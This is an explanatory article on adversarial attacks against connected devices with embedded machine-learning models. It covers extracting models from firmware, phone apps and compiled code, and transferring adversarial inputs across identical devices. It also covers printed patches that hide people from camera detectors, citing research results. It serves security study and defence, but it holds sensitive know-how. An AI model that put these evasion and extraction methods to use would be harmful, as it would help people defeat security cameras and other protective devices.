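# Adversarial attacks on AI-based connected devices and the risk of large-scale compromise

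## Connected devices with built-in models, and two ways to attack them

A connected device, usually called an Internet of Things (IoT) device, is a physical product with its own processor and a network connection, such as a doorbell camera, a smart speaker, a robot vacuum cleaner or a sensor on a factory pump. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of NIST, the US standards agency, an IoT device has at least one sensor or actuator (a part that moves or switches something) and at least one network interface. Congress adopted this definition in the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020. Security researchers usually count home routers as well, although a router doesn't sense or move anything. NIST also distinguishes the device from the product a customer buys, which may include a hub, a phone app and a cloud service. Whoever controls the app or the cloud service may be able to control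 the device without touching it.

Many of these devices now run a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. A model that runs on the device is called an embedded model, and it gives attackers a second target. The older method of attack is to break into the device's software. In the newer one, attackers leave the software alone and give the model an input designed to cause a mistake. Manufacturers ship thousands or millions of units with the same software and often the same model, so an attack that works on one unit may work on the rest.

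### How many devices run models, and why

Nobody has a reliable count of connected devices with built-in models. IoT Analytics, a market-research firm, estimated that there were 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025 and that less than 1% of them, so fewer than about 211 million, had a dedicated chip for running models. A rival firm, Transforma Insights (2026), estimated that 1.8 billion devices already had AI on board at the end of 2024, more than eight times as many.

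Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definition. Small models also run on microcontrollers, the cheap general-purpose chips inside most appliances, and a count of dedicated accelerators misses many of these. ABI Research's *TinyML AI Chipset Shipments to Top 4.1 Billion by 2031* forecasts that microcontrollers will lead the market for small-device AI chips through the decade. The higher figure is an estimate rather than a count. Transforma Insights (2025) bases its forecasts on the expected adoption of on-board AI for each of 257 applications in each of 196 countries. The true number could be a couple of hundred million or a couple of billion. In the firm's model, consumer products make up 80% of the expected total in 2033, and audio-visual equipment is the largest single use.

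Makers have several reasons to put the model on the device. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone apps with built-in models (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists three: recordings are more private because they stay with the user, responses are faster because no data travels to a distant server and back, and the app works without a connection. All three also apply to other devices. For example, a robot that must stop before it hits a child cannot wait for a slow network. A device that does its own analysis also saves its maker money on cloud processing and storage, as Transforma Insights points out.

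However, TechInsights' *Edge AI chips Aren't Coming to Smart Home Devices* (2025) found smart-home makers relying more on the cloud, where they can easily upgrade models and add features. Of the $7 billion spent on chips for smart-home AI, barely 5% would go to chips in the devices. Data-centre chips cost far more apiece than the chip in a doorbell, so the share of devices with some model on board could be much higher than 5%. Still, much of the smart equipment in homes sends its data elsewhere for analysis, so an attacker who takes such a device apart will not find the main model inside.

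Engineers usually train an embedded model on a large machine, compress it to fit, and install it on a device with little memory, computing power or battery (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). Quantization, a common form of compression, stores the model's numbers at lower precision. A weight (a number the model learns in training) commonly takes four bytes during training. Quantization to 8-bit integers rounds it to one of 256 levels and stores it in one byte, so a model with five million weights shrinks from 20 megabytes to five.

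The rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary inputs, but the loss may be larger or smaller on hostile ones. Cherappa, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats*, warn that accuracy on clean data does not predict resistance to attack, and that engineers must test the model at the precision the device will use. Huang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers built a model with a hidden malicious behaviour that appeared only when standard quantization rounded the weights, so a test of the original full-precision model would have missed it.

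### From camera frame to alert

A doorbell camera, for example, should alert its owner when a person comes to the door. The numbers here are illustrative. The image sensor turns light into a grid of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, about six million numbers. A small model cannot process that many, so preprocessing code shrinks the frame to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about 150,000 numbers, and rescales each from the range 0–255 to 0–1.

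The runtime, the program that executes the model on the device's chip, then passes these numbers through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and outputs the result. The final output is a score for "person", in this case 0.60. Ordinary code then runs again and compares the score with a threshold of 0.50. If the score is higher, the camera sends an alert to the owner's phone, usually through the maker's cloud service.

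The model receives only the preprocessed numbers, so if they are misleading, nothing later in the chain corrects them. To affect the model, an attacker's alteration therefore has to survive the lens, the shrinking and the rescaling. The threshold then turns the model's score into a yes or a no, so an attacker who wants to pass unseen only has to lower the score from 0.60 to just under 0.50, not to near zero. If the owner has raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, a smaller drop is enough.

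### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered or designed so that a model gives a wrong output, or one the attacker has chosen. The standard mathematical version starts from a genuine input x, here the list of pixel values, and adds a small change d:

x' = x + d, where every element of d is at most e in size.

The attacker chooses the change d to raise the model's loss, within a limit e that keeps the change small everywhere. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. Training lowers it by adjusting the weights while the examples stay fixed, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the example.

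A model that consists of a single weighted sum shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and suppose e is 0.02. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 that is about five steps out of 255, which few people would notice. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and increases every input that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change moves the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. But all 1,000 push the same way, and the total shift is e times the sum of the absolute weights:

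0.02 × (1,000 × 0.01) = 0.2.

A frame that scored 0.60 now scores 0.40, and the camera sends no alert. The same method with the signs reversed raises the score of an empty doorstep from 0.35 to 0.55, and the camera sends a false alert.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.006, some thirty times smaller than the shift from a deliberate attack. This is why a camera can work well through rain, glare and a dirty lens and still fail against a change that is fainter than any of them. If the number of inputs doubles and the weights stay as large as before, the possible shift doubles while the change to each pixel stays the same.

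A similar method works on real models, which are more complex than a single sum. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each input value, the direction in which a slight change would raise the error and how steeply the error would rise. The method uses only the direction and changes every value by the full e. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes the change as d = e · sign(∇J), where J is the loss, and notes that a larger e makes the attack succeed more often but also makes people more likely to see the change. In the 2014 experiments, an imperceptible change of this kind altered the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, gave to a photograph. Another network misclassified 89.4% of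 inputs altered by this method, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence does not show that an input is unaltered.

Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the weighted sum above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged that explanation by examining how networks behave along the path from an original image to its adversarial version. If the linear account were right, the network's output should change in a straight line along that path. Instead, the path crossed many separate linear pieces, and tended to cross more of them than a path in a random direction did. The sum with 1,000 inputs therefore describes a linear model exactly but gives only an intuition for a deep one, although the attack still works.

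The gradient recipe also requires white-box access, which is knowledge of the model's structure and weights. Attackers without it can build an adversarial input on a different model and hope it also fools the target, which is called transfer. The limit e describes a laboratory setting in which the attacker can edit every pixel. Someone in front of a camera usually cannot, and instead changes a small area by a lot. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites stop signs that models mistook for speed-limit signs and people whose glasses led a recognition system to misidentify them.

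### Deceived devices and compromised devices

Ordinary intrusion requires none of this mathematics. Many devices ship with a default password that is the same on every unit and that owners never change. Others have an unpatched flaw, a known programming mistake for which the device has not received or installed a fix. A third common weakness is command injection, in which the device takes text from outside, such as an entry on a settings page, and passes it to its operating system without properly checking it. The operating system then runs part of the text as a command.

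Such weaknesses are harder to manage on a camera than on a laptop. *IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government*, a NIST draft by Fagan, Megas and colleagues (2026), notes that many IoT products lack features common in conventional computing equipment. It adds that data and control may lie partly outside the owner's systems, such as when a voice-activated printer sends the audio it picks up to a cloud service.

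An attack can either deceive a device or compromise it. A deceived device has a misled model, but its owner still controls the software. On a compromised device, the attacker can command or change the software. Cherappa and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters the input does not need to take over the device, and that its conventional security measurements can look normal during the attack. Those measurements are accurate, because a camera can fail to detect a burglar while its password is still secret, its software is genuine and its connection is encrypted.

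Deceiving a device's model gives an attacker less than compromising the device itself. A deceived camera can miss a person or report one who is not there, but only while the misleading input is in front of it. An attacker who compromises the camera can use it for anything its hardware allows, including spying on its owner or attacking other machines, possibly for months. The two attacks also need different fixes. A software update that closes a command-injection flaw doesn't make the model harder to fool, and a more robust model doesn't protect a device that still has its default password.

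Researchers have worked more on deceiving embedded models than on protecting them from deception. In the 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, roughly a third of the work on attacks concerns adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers address them. This finding applies to research on models that run on devices. Vassilev and colleagues devote a section to general defences, but few people seem to have checked whether those defences fit on a small processor.

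### Three positions for an attacker

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by where they act. An input-level attacker controls what reaches the model while the device is in use, without changing the model or the software. A model-level attacker accesses the stored model to copy it or change its weights. An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the device while it runs the model, and may recover the model from memory even if the maker encrypted it in storage.

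Strictly speaking, only an attacker who manipulates a device's inputs deceives it. Someone who rewrites the model on a victim's camera has compromised the camera, even if every other program on it is untouched. An attacker can also buy the same kind of camera, open it at home and copy its model. The victim's camera has not yet been deceived or compromised, but the attacker now has the white-box access that the gradient method requires.

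The three positions differ in how easy they are to reach. On phones, Huang and colleagues consider controlling the inputs the least practical, because users decide what their phones photograph or record. Getting access to the stored model is often more practical, since every customer receives a copy. So is observing the model as it runs on the attacker's own phone, though observing it on someone else's phone is much harder.

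The first of these judgements needs revising for many connected devices. Controlling the input is the step most likely to fail in an attack on a phone app, but it may be the easy part of an attack on a device that watches or listens to a shared space all day. The owner of a doorbell camera does not choose who walks up to the door, and a speaker in a living room picks up the television as well as the family.

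### From one device to a fleet

Two of the 2026 surveys seem to disagree about whether local models make devices safer. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that running the model locally reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device itself. Huang and colleagues write that it creates new attack surfaces, because strangers now have the model in their possession. These claims can both be true, since a household that keeps its recordings at home can be attacked in fewer ways, while everyone who buys the camera gets a copy of the same model.

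A weakness in one device becomes a weakness in a whole fleet only if the other devices share whatever the attacker exploited and the attacker can deliver the attack to each of them. A fleet here means all units of a product, or all devices that share a model, a software version or a cloud service.

Devices share software and models largely because their makers build them that way. Devices running identical software have the same flaws, which criminals exploit to assemble botnets, sets of compromised devices under one operator's command. Identical or related models allow cross-node attacks, in which an attacker uses the model from one device to make adversarial inputs for others. These attacks transfer less reliably than software exploits, though, because a different camera angle, preprocessing step or level of quantization can spoil an adversarial input that worked on the attacker's own device.

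The two methods differ more in how they reach each device. Huang and colleagues caution that having a model does not by itself let an attacker control the input to other people's devices. An intruder can try the same default password on a million cameras over the internet with almost no extra effort per camera, but a printed pattern that fools all of them has to appear in front of each one.

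## How one opened device exposes every copy of its model

An attacker can buy a camera identical to the victim's, then copy its storage and observe its processor for as long as they like, usually without the maker ever knowing.

### How an owner gets the model out

The easiest way to get the model is to read the device's stored files. A device's firmware, the software it keeps in permanent storage, contains the model either as a separate file or as part of the program. Phone apps store their models similarly, and Huang and colleagues describe tools that unpack an app and search it for file extensions and words typical of machine-learning software. If the maker hasn't encrypted the file, the attacker now has the model.

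If the maker has encrypted the model, an attacker can wait for the device to decrypt it. The runtime needs decrypted weights to do its calculations, so a plain copy of the model normally appears in memory whenever the device uses it. Someone who controls the device can pause the program, or insert their own code, and copy the model from memory. Encryption therefore protects the model mainly from people who have the file but not a device that decrypts it. The main exception is a device that runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor that the rest of the software cannot read.

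An attacker who can't reach the file or the memory can still measure the chip from outside. A processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) explains how attackers exploit this with a technique first used against encryption chips. The attacker feeds the device known inputs and records its power use, then works out the hidden values one byte at a time. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can calculate how the power use would have varied for each one and keep the value that best matches the recordings.

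In *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used physical measurements of this kind to recover the layers, neurons, activation functions and weights of a network on a small device. They fed the network random inputs and needed none of its training data. Huang and colleagues describe a timing attack, in which a program on the same processor times its own memory accesses while the model runs and infers from the delays which operations the model is performing.

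These measurements take patience and equipment, and the attacker has to be next to the chip. But Joud and colleagues point out that the attacker can take them on a clone of the target device, without access to the victim's own unit.

### Models taken from phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the best-known count of exposed models, covered 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores, of which 1,468 carried their own models. Of those 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy the model.

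The team then tried to extract the encrypted models with a deliberately simple tool that searched an app's memory on the researchers' own phone. They picked 82 apps but could get only 29 to start their machine-learning feature, partly because many were banking or loan apps that required a local bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper prints 66%). In most of these 18, the decrypted model was still in memory when the app was about to release that memory. One loan app had encrypted each model and then the archive containing them, but the researchers still found the unencrypted versions.

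Sun and colleagues contacted twelve major vendors, and five replied. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models. Encryption may be more common today, so the 41% figure may be out of date. But the underlying difficulty remains, because an ordinary app still has to decrypt its model to use it.

### Models taken from compiled code

Makers of small devices often compile a model into machine code for one type of chip. Others convert it into a proprietary format that only the chip vendor's runtime can read. Either way, the attacker finds no model file that ordinary software can open.

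Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroScope*, got round this by recording the data instead of reading the code. A given operation, such as a convolution (which slides a small filter across an image), produces the same output from the same input on any chip, so the researchers could identify each step from the numbers that enter and leave it. They trained small networks to recognise twelve common operations on 1.2 million artificial pairs of inputs and outputs.

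Many devices run their models on an accelerator chip, and outsiders cannot see the intermediate steps inside it. To get around this, the researchers hid the accelerator from the runtime, which then ran the model on the ordinary processor instead.

The method was tested with known models on two development boards, one from NXP and one from Texas Instruments. The recovered architecture was identical to the true one in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the board and the model. Every error came from confusing two similar operations, average pooling and maximum pooling.

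NeuroScope recovers a model's architecture, meaning its layers and their connections, but not its weights. The attacker must still train a substitute with the same architecture, make adversarial inputs on it and hope that they transfer to the original model. Security researchers call this partial knowledge gray-box access.

To test how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker, Wu and colleagues attacked a closed-source image classifier that comes with the software for a third board. They recovered 58 operations whose arrangement looked identical to MobileNet v2, a public design for small devices, although they had no original to check it against. They then trained a public MobileNet v2 further to imitate the board's answers on 1,000 images, and used it to make adversarial versions of those images. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with ResNet-50, a different public design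 that an attacker who knew nothing about the target might use. The board's model classified 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly. The table shows its accuracy on the altered images; lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Largest change to any pixel (e) | Substitute with the recovered design | Substitute of a different design | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.2% | 63.8% | 2.6 |
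| 0.1 | 37.6% | 49.9% | 12.3 |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 35.6% | 12.6 |

The recovered architecture helped at every strength, but by less than three percentage points for the faintest changes. The gain may not come from the architecture alone, because the public MobileNet v2 came with trained weights. If the vendor had started from similar weights, the substitute would have resembled the target in both weights and architecture, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

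In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) also recovered the weights. Their tool uses a language model, GPT-4o, to work out from decompiled code what each function does, then runs the program to find the weights in memory. They tested it on 96 programs they had compiled from twelve common models. From the 88 programs without quantization, they rebuilt models nearly identical to the originals.

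The researchers had more difficulty with quantized models. A quantized program stores whole numbers and multiplies them by scaling factors to restore the original range, and the compiler can mix these factors up with the program's other multiplications. In some cases the tool therefore recovered each layer's weights only up to an unknown multiple, which the researchers had to estimate by comparing outputs. On the eight quantized programs, the rebuilt model gave the same top answer as the original for 72% of inputs on average. The paper does not measure how well adversarial inputs made on such an imperfect copy work against the original, but NeuroScope's results suggest that even a rougher copy is useful.

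### How little of this concerns cameras and speakers

The studies with large samples are about phones. Wu and colleagues used development boards, which engineers buy to program. They acknowledge that their method fails if a maker removes the debugging ports and features it depends on, and that it doesn't yet work on runtimes that cannot fall back to the ordinary processor, such as one for Nvidia's Jetson boards. Li and colleagues started with the complete program, which an attacker would first have to extract from a device.

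Nobody seems to have unpacked the firmware of several thousand cameras, speakers and robots and counted the unprotected models, as Sun and colleagues did for apps. The phone figures could be too high or too low for these devices. Camera firmware may be harder to get than an app, which anyone can download, but many cheap devices lack security features that phones have. The evidence shows that a capable owner can often recover a model, but not how often this is easy on the products people have at home.

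### The cross-node attack

Once the attacker has the model, the next step is to use it against other people's devices. Two papers from October 2026, largely by the same team, call this a cross-node attack: Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. A node is one device among many that received their model from the same source. The attacker extracts the model M from a node they control, and uses it to find a change d, no larger than e, for which

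M(x + d) = y,

where x is a genuine input and y is the answer the attacker wants. They then present x + d to another node, whose model is M′, and succeed if M′(x + d) = y as well.

An ordinary transfer attack has the same form, but the attacker has never seen inside the target or a copy of it. They have to build M from guesses about the target's design and training data, so the adversarial input may exploit a quirk of M that the target lacks. In a cross-node attack, M comes from the same source as M′, and in most fleets they are the same model.

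An adversarial input that fools a model on one device should also fool an identical model on another, because a model without built-in randomness always gives the same output for the same input. In *Mind Your Boundaries*, adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method on one copy of a model fooled the other copies 100% of the time. This figure is the cross-node success rate (C-ASR in the papers), the share of adversarial inputs made on one device's model that also deceive another's. The Anti-ASR, also used in the papers, is 100% minus the C-ASR.

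The 100% figure is more a consequence of shipping identical software than a discovery about neural networks. The experiments used standard image classifiers and public image collections, with phone apps as the imagined setting. Every copy received exactly the same altered image, which would not happen with real cameras on two different doors.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* also tested the case where the maker trains a separate model for each device. Adversarial inputs made using one device's model still fooled another's in roughly 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the strength of the attack. This test is easier than the one in *Mind Your Boundaries* because it counts any wrong answer as a success, not just a particular one. Even so, separately trained models evidently make many of the same mistakes.

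Some defences that work against outsiders also fail here, because the attacker has a copy of the defence. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a model to resist hostile inputs by including some in its training data. An attacker who has the trained model can search privately for inputs that still fool it. In both papers, adversarial training stopped none of the cross-node attacks.

### Why identical weights give no protection

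The damage depends on how similar the two models are, as the earlier weighted sum with 1,000 inputs shows. On the attacker's own device, A, the altered input lowers the score by 0.2.

Now suppose that device B has weights of the same size, but that a share q of them have the opposite sign to A's. The attacker presents the input made for A. Wherever the signs agree, the change lowers B's score as intended. Wherever they differ, it raises the score by the same amount. The total fall on B is

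0.2 × [(1 − q) − q] = 0.2 × (1 − 2q).

If the devices are identical, q is 0 and B's score falls by 0.2, from 0.60 to 0.40. If a tenth of the signs differ, the score falls by 0.16, to 0.44, and the camera still misses the visitor. At q = 0.25 the effect is half as large and the score falls to the threshold of 0.50, so a visitor who had scored 0.61 would still set off the alert. At q = 0.5 the helpful and unhelpful changes cancel, and the attack does no better than random noise.

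Even when a quarter of the weights are changed (q = 0.25), which is a lot, the attacker can restore the original effect by doubling e from 0.02 to 0.04. This makes the alteration more visible, at about ten brightness steps out of 255 instead of five.

The same arithmetic shows why a maker's original model is especially worth guarding: an input made on the original keeps more of its effect on other devices than an input made on one device's variant. Suppose the maker gives every device its own variant by flipping the signs of a random share r of the original's weights. An input made on the original keeps a fraction 1 − 2r of its effect on any device. Two variants differ wherever exactly one of them has a flipped sign, which is a share 2r(1 − r) of the weights, so an input made on one keeps only (1 − 2r)² of its effect on the other. With r = 0.15, these fractions are 70% and 49%.

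The measurements show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested VeilNN, a defence that gives every device a different variant of the model, and found that attackers who had the original succeeded 80.03% of the time, against 45.51% for attackers who had only one device's variant. But the sum is a rough guide at best. It predicts that attacks from a variant to the original should work as well as attacks from the original to a variant, but attacks from a variant to the original succeeded only 41.61% of the time.

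### Why so many devices carry the same model

In practice q is usually 0, because identical units are the cheapest to make. Zhang and colleagues point out that a vendor can't retrain a model for every download. Uniform software also helps the attacker because all units shrink and rescale their images with the same code, so an alteration that survives this step on one unit is likely to survive it on the others.

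Devices from different brands can also share a model. Many app developers buy their models from specialist suppliers, and Sun and colleagues found that only 22% of the encrypted models in their sample were unique to one app. One model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a living person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. The models that the researchers extracted from 18 apps also affected 347 others. If camera and doorbell makers buy from shared suppliers to a similar degree, an attacker could open a cheap camera and obtain the model used in an expensive one, and the buyers of both would have no way to tell.

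### Products that share only an ancestor

Two products with different models can also share a weakness if both models were built from the same public one. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often use transfer learning: they take a public model that is already trained, keep most of its layers unchanged, and train only the last few on their own examples. A flower identifier and a skin-cancer checker may be the same network except for the final layers.

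Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, used this against Android apps. They extracted an app's model and compared its list of layers with those of the public models on TensorFlow Hub, an online library. They measured similarity by counting the layers that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one list into the other, and took a similarity of 80% or more as a sign that the app's model was built from the public one. They then compared the stored numbers layer by layer to see which layers the developer had left unchanged. When they built a model by following TensorFlow's own tutorial, 98.72% of it was still identical to the public model it was based on.

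The researchers couldn't run a gradient attack on the extracted model directly, because TensorFlow Lite, the common phone format they studied, can run a model but not calculate its gradients. Instead, they took the public model it was built from and trained a stand-in to distinguish the class they wanted to attack from everything else. They made adversarial images on the stand-in and gave them to the app's model. The attack succeeded on 38 of 53 apps (71.7%), including apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs.

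All 53 apps used transfer learning, so the 72% figure can't be extended to all apps with models. The attackers also still needed the app's model to identify its ancestor. The result is a problem for app makers because the adversarial inputs came from a descendant of a public model, and makers can't withdraw that public model. The attackers took this indirect route because gradients were hard to calculate on the app's own model, which has since become easier. Huang and colleagues describe later tools that convert phone models back into a form that allows gradients to be calculated, so an attacker can run a white-box attack on the extracted model itself.

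In the weighted sum, an attack built on the public model that a maker started from works nearly as well as one built on the maker's own model. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 weights come straight from the public model, and the maker has retrained the other 100, changing the sign of half of them. Then q is 0.05, and an input made on the public model still lowers the score by 0.18. A real network probably offers more protection, because the maker retrains the last layers, which determine how the output of all the earlier layers affects the result.

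### What quantization changes

Quantization, which most small devices need anyway, can't protect one unit of a product from an attack developed on another. Both units carry the same rounded weights, so q is still 0.

A maker might run a model with weights rounded to 8 bits in its cameras and the full-precision version in its cloud service. The weighted sum suggests that an attack on one would carry over to the other almost unchanged. The attacker relies on the signs of the weights, and the usual rounding schemes can turn a small positive weight into zero but can't make it negative. The few weights that become zero were too small to matter much.

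Deep networks are less predictable, because small rounding errors pass from layer to layer. Joud and colleagues stress that the same abstract model can behave differently on a microcontroller and on a large processor, because designers may have to alter its weights to suit the hardware. But they note that attacks developed on one model remain highly effective against similar ones.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin concluded in *Publishing Efficient On-Device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2023) that releasing a small version of a model makes the large version easier to attack. If they are right, a company that keeps its best model on its own servers may still expose it by selling devices that run a compressed version. This matters particularly for smart-home equipment, whose makers do much of the analysis in the cloud.

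The 2026 papers add only a little. In *Mind Your Boundaries*, Zhang and colleagues applied 16-bit quantization to models already protected by their defence, BMO, which varies the weights from device to device. Quantization made only a small difference. At a medium setting, the cross-node success rate rose from 41.66% to 44.70%, while at stronger settings the quantized models resisted slightly better than the originals. However, 16-bit quantization is milder than the 8-bit quantization common on small devices, and the researchers did not test inputs made at one precision on a model at another.

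Quantization does hinder the attacker at an earlier stage, if they have only the compiled program and must rebuild the model from it. Li and colleagues rebuilt ordinary compiled models almost perfectly but quantized ones only approximately, though eight programs are a small sample. An attacker who finds the model in a standard file avoids the problem altogether.

### Holding the model is not controlling the input

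The cross-node success rate covers only what happens after the adversarial input has reached the other device. Zhang and colleagues gave each altered image directly to the other copies of the model, so delivery never failed in their experiments. They therefore did not test the step that Huang and colleagues question, since having the model does not give an attacker control of another user's inputs. In their survey, Huang and colleagues consider it impractical and detectable to alter those inputs or insert malicious code into a phone app once the app is in use.

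The mathematics still holds despite the objection, but less can be inferred from it. A rate of 100% means that the attacker needs no new model for the next camera. They still need to get the input in front of that camera, at an angle and in light where the pattern works. If they can do that at 50 doors out of a million, they can deceive at most 50 cameras, even with a perfect copy of the model.

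## Getting a deceptive input to many devices

The number of devices an attacker deceives is the number they reach multiplied by the share on which the input works. An input that works only 1% of the time but reaches one device in each of a million homes deceives 10,000 devices, far more than a pattern that always works but is shown at only 50 doors. Whether a laboratory attack scales therefore tends to depend on delivery, which varies heavily by channel. For example, a sound reaches every microphone within earshot, and an attacker can resend a message with almost no effort.

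### One pattern for many images

The gradient method tailors a change to one image. A camera records hundreds of images of a person walking past, and the attacker can't print a new pattern for each, so they need a universal perturbation, a single change that works on almost any image.

In the weighted sum with 1,000 inputs, the change is already universal. The attacker looks only at the signs of the weights, so the same d lowers the score of every frame by 0.2. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so the attacker searches for one pattern p that does well on average:

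choose p to maximise the average of J(A(x, p, t)) over many images x and conditions t.

J is the loss, as before, and A places the pattern in the image under conditions t, such as a particular size, tilt and brightness. Varying t at random helps the pattern work in positions and lighting that the attacker can't control.

An adversarial patch is a universal perturbation confined to a small area. The attacker can print it, and it doesn't have to be faint. Suppose a patch covers 100 of the 1,000 inputs. To lower the score by 0.2, it must change each of those 100 by 0.2, instead of the 0.02 that is enough when all 1,000 change. Anyone would notice a change of 0.2, which is about 51 brightness steps out of 255, but often nobody is there to see what a doorstep camera records.

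At twice the distance, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels. It then has only 25 inputs and must change each by 0.8, close to the most that a scale from 0 to 1 allows. At four times the distance, no pattern would be strong enough. This calculation overstates the effect of distance, because the person also shrinks and becomes harder to detect. Angle and lighting matter too, since a tilted patch looks narrower and glare reduces its contrast. *AdvScene* (2026) adds printing errors and sensor noise to the list.

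### What the camera does to the pattern

Every camera also has an image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a normal photograph before a model receives it. The processor removes noise and adjusts colour and contrast, and each manufacturer does this differently. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) showed that these differences can stop a patch from working.

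The researchers built a small network that imitates the processor and has six adjustable settings. Their program then alternated between 20 steps of improving the patch and 20 steps of searching for the camera settings that weakened it most. The patch was therefore trained against the settings least favourable to it.

For the physical test, one participant carried a patch and another, as a control, carried none. The team photographed them in four sessions with two cameras and four phones, taking 120 pictures per patch, 20 with each device. The same person-detection model, a version of the widely used YOLOv5, analysed every picture. The table shows how often each patch hid its carrier.

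| Patch | Lowest rate on any camera | Highest rate on any camera | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch, a design from 2019 | 0% (iPhone) | 35% (Canon) | 17.5% |
| New method without the simulated processor | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Full new method | 90% | 100% | 95.8% |

With 20 pictures per camera, a difference of five percentage points amounts to one photograph, but the gap between the old patch and the new one is far too large to be chance. The attackers had white-box access to the detector, so the experiment resembles a fleet in which several brands share one model but use different cameras. Devices in a single product line also share the same camera, so an attacker who tunes a patch on their own unit may not need the simulated processor.

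Retraining the detector on such patches cut the success rate from 95.8% to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the test appears to have used existing patches rather than new ones made against the retrained detector.

### Patches on faces, clothes and cars

*Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no access to the target's model. The researchers optimised black-and-white cheek patches against three public face detectors at once, hoping that patches that worked on all three would work on others. The success rate reached 97.5% at 60 cm against research detectors not used in the design. The patches also hid faces from the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, from the payment app Alipay, and from a commercial surveillance camera with an infrared thermometer. The evidence for these products is mainly example photographs,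 so the attack's reliability on them is unclear.

The patches measured 5 by 6 cm, and narrower ones lost much of their effect. Hiding a face also has limited uses, because Alipay doesn't approve a payment when it fails to find a face, and a face-recognition door lock would presumably stay shut.

Cameras on poles and buildings are harder to fool because they look down from several metres away. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed patterns on clothing and filmed the wearer from a height of 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. YOLOv5 detected the person nearly always in ordinary clothes, but only 8.7% of the time in the patterned clothes when they stood still. The rate rose to 35.6% when they walked, because moving arms and folding cloth break up the pattern. In other tests, patterns made for one YOLO version often worked on another (87% of the time in the best case),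 but they worked only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. A pattern like this might therefore work on many cameras with related detectors, but not on every camera in a city.

The newest tests differ in their results on distance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres, from 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. In the clothing tests, which ran from 5 to 30 metres, some detectors failed more often further away. Ma and colleagues found that the effect of distance varied from model to model. Results also depend on lighting and the object that carries the patch. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), which filmed printed patches on cars from the air, a measure of the detector's confidence fell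 to 0.208 in one combination of car and lighting but only to 0.746 in another.

### Hiding for a whole video

Success rates per frame overstate how well a person can hide, because a camera takes many frames and one detection may be enough to trigger an alert. If a patch works on a share p of frames, independently each time, the chance that it hides someone in all of n frames is pⁿ. For the walker above, p is 0.644, so the chance of staying hidden for ten frames is about 1%, compared with about 40% for someone standing still. Consecutive frames look alike, so missed detections come in runs and the attacker does better than this. In a simulated road junction, Huang, Ren and colleagues recorded a typical longest run of about 11 missed frames, which is less than half a second at 25 frames a second.

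A false alarm is much easier to cause because the pattern has to work only once. If it works on a fraction p of frames, its chance of working at least once in n frames is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a pattern that works on 10% of frames has a 65% chance of success within ten.

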